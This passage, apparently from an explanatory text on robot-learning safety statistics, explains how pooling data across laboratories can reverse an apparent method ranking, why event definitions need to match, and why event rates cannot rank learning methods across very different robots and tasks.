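| Both added together | 93 events in 12 hours (7.8 an hour) | 78 events in 12 hours (6.5 an hour) |

The new method halves the event rate in both laboratories, but its rate looks higher when the data are pooled because it spent most of its hours on the difficult task. Averaging the reductions from the two laboratories correctly gives a halving. The laboratories also need compatible event definitions. If one counted forces above 40 N and the other counted forces above 60 N, a reader with the raw logs could recount both at 60 N.

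Safety records can't support a single ranking of methods across all robots. Bohlinger and Peters' simulated G1 humanoid fell about 320 times an hour over its whole training run, while the USB arm with SEVI had 5 unsafe events an hour. The rates differ because learning to balance is a very different task from learning to insert a plug, and they would still differ if the two teams swapped learning methods. Dividing each count by a baseline doesn't solve the problem, because a method can then look good on one robot only because the baseline there was unusually bad.
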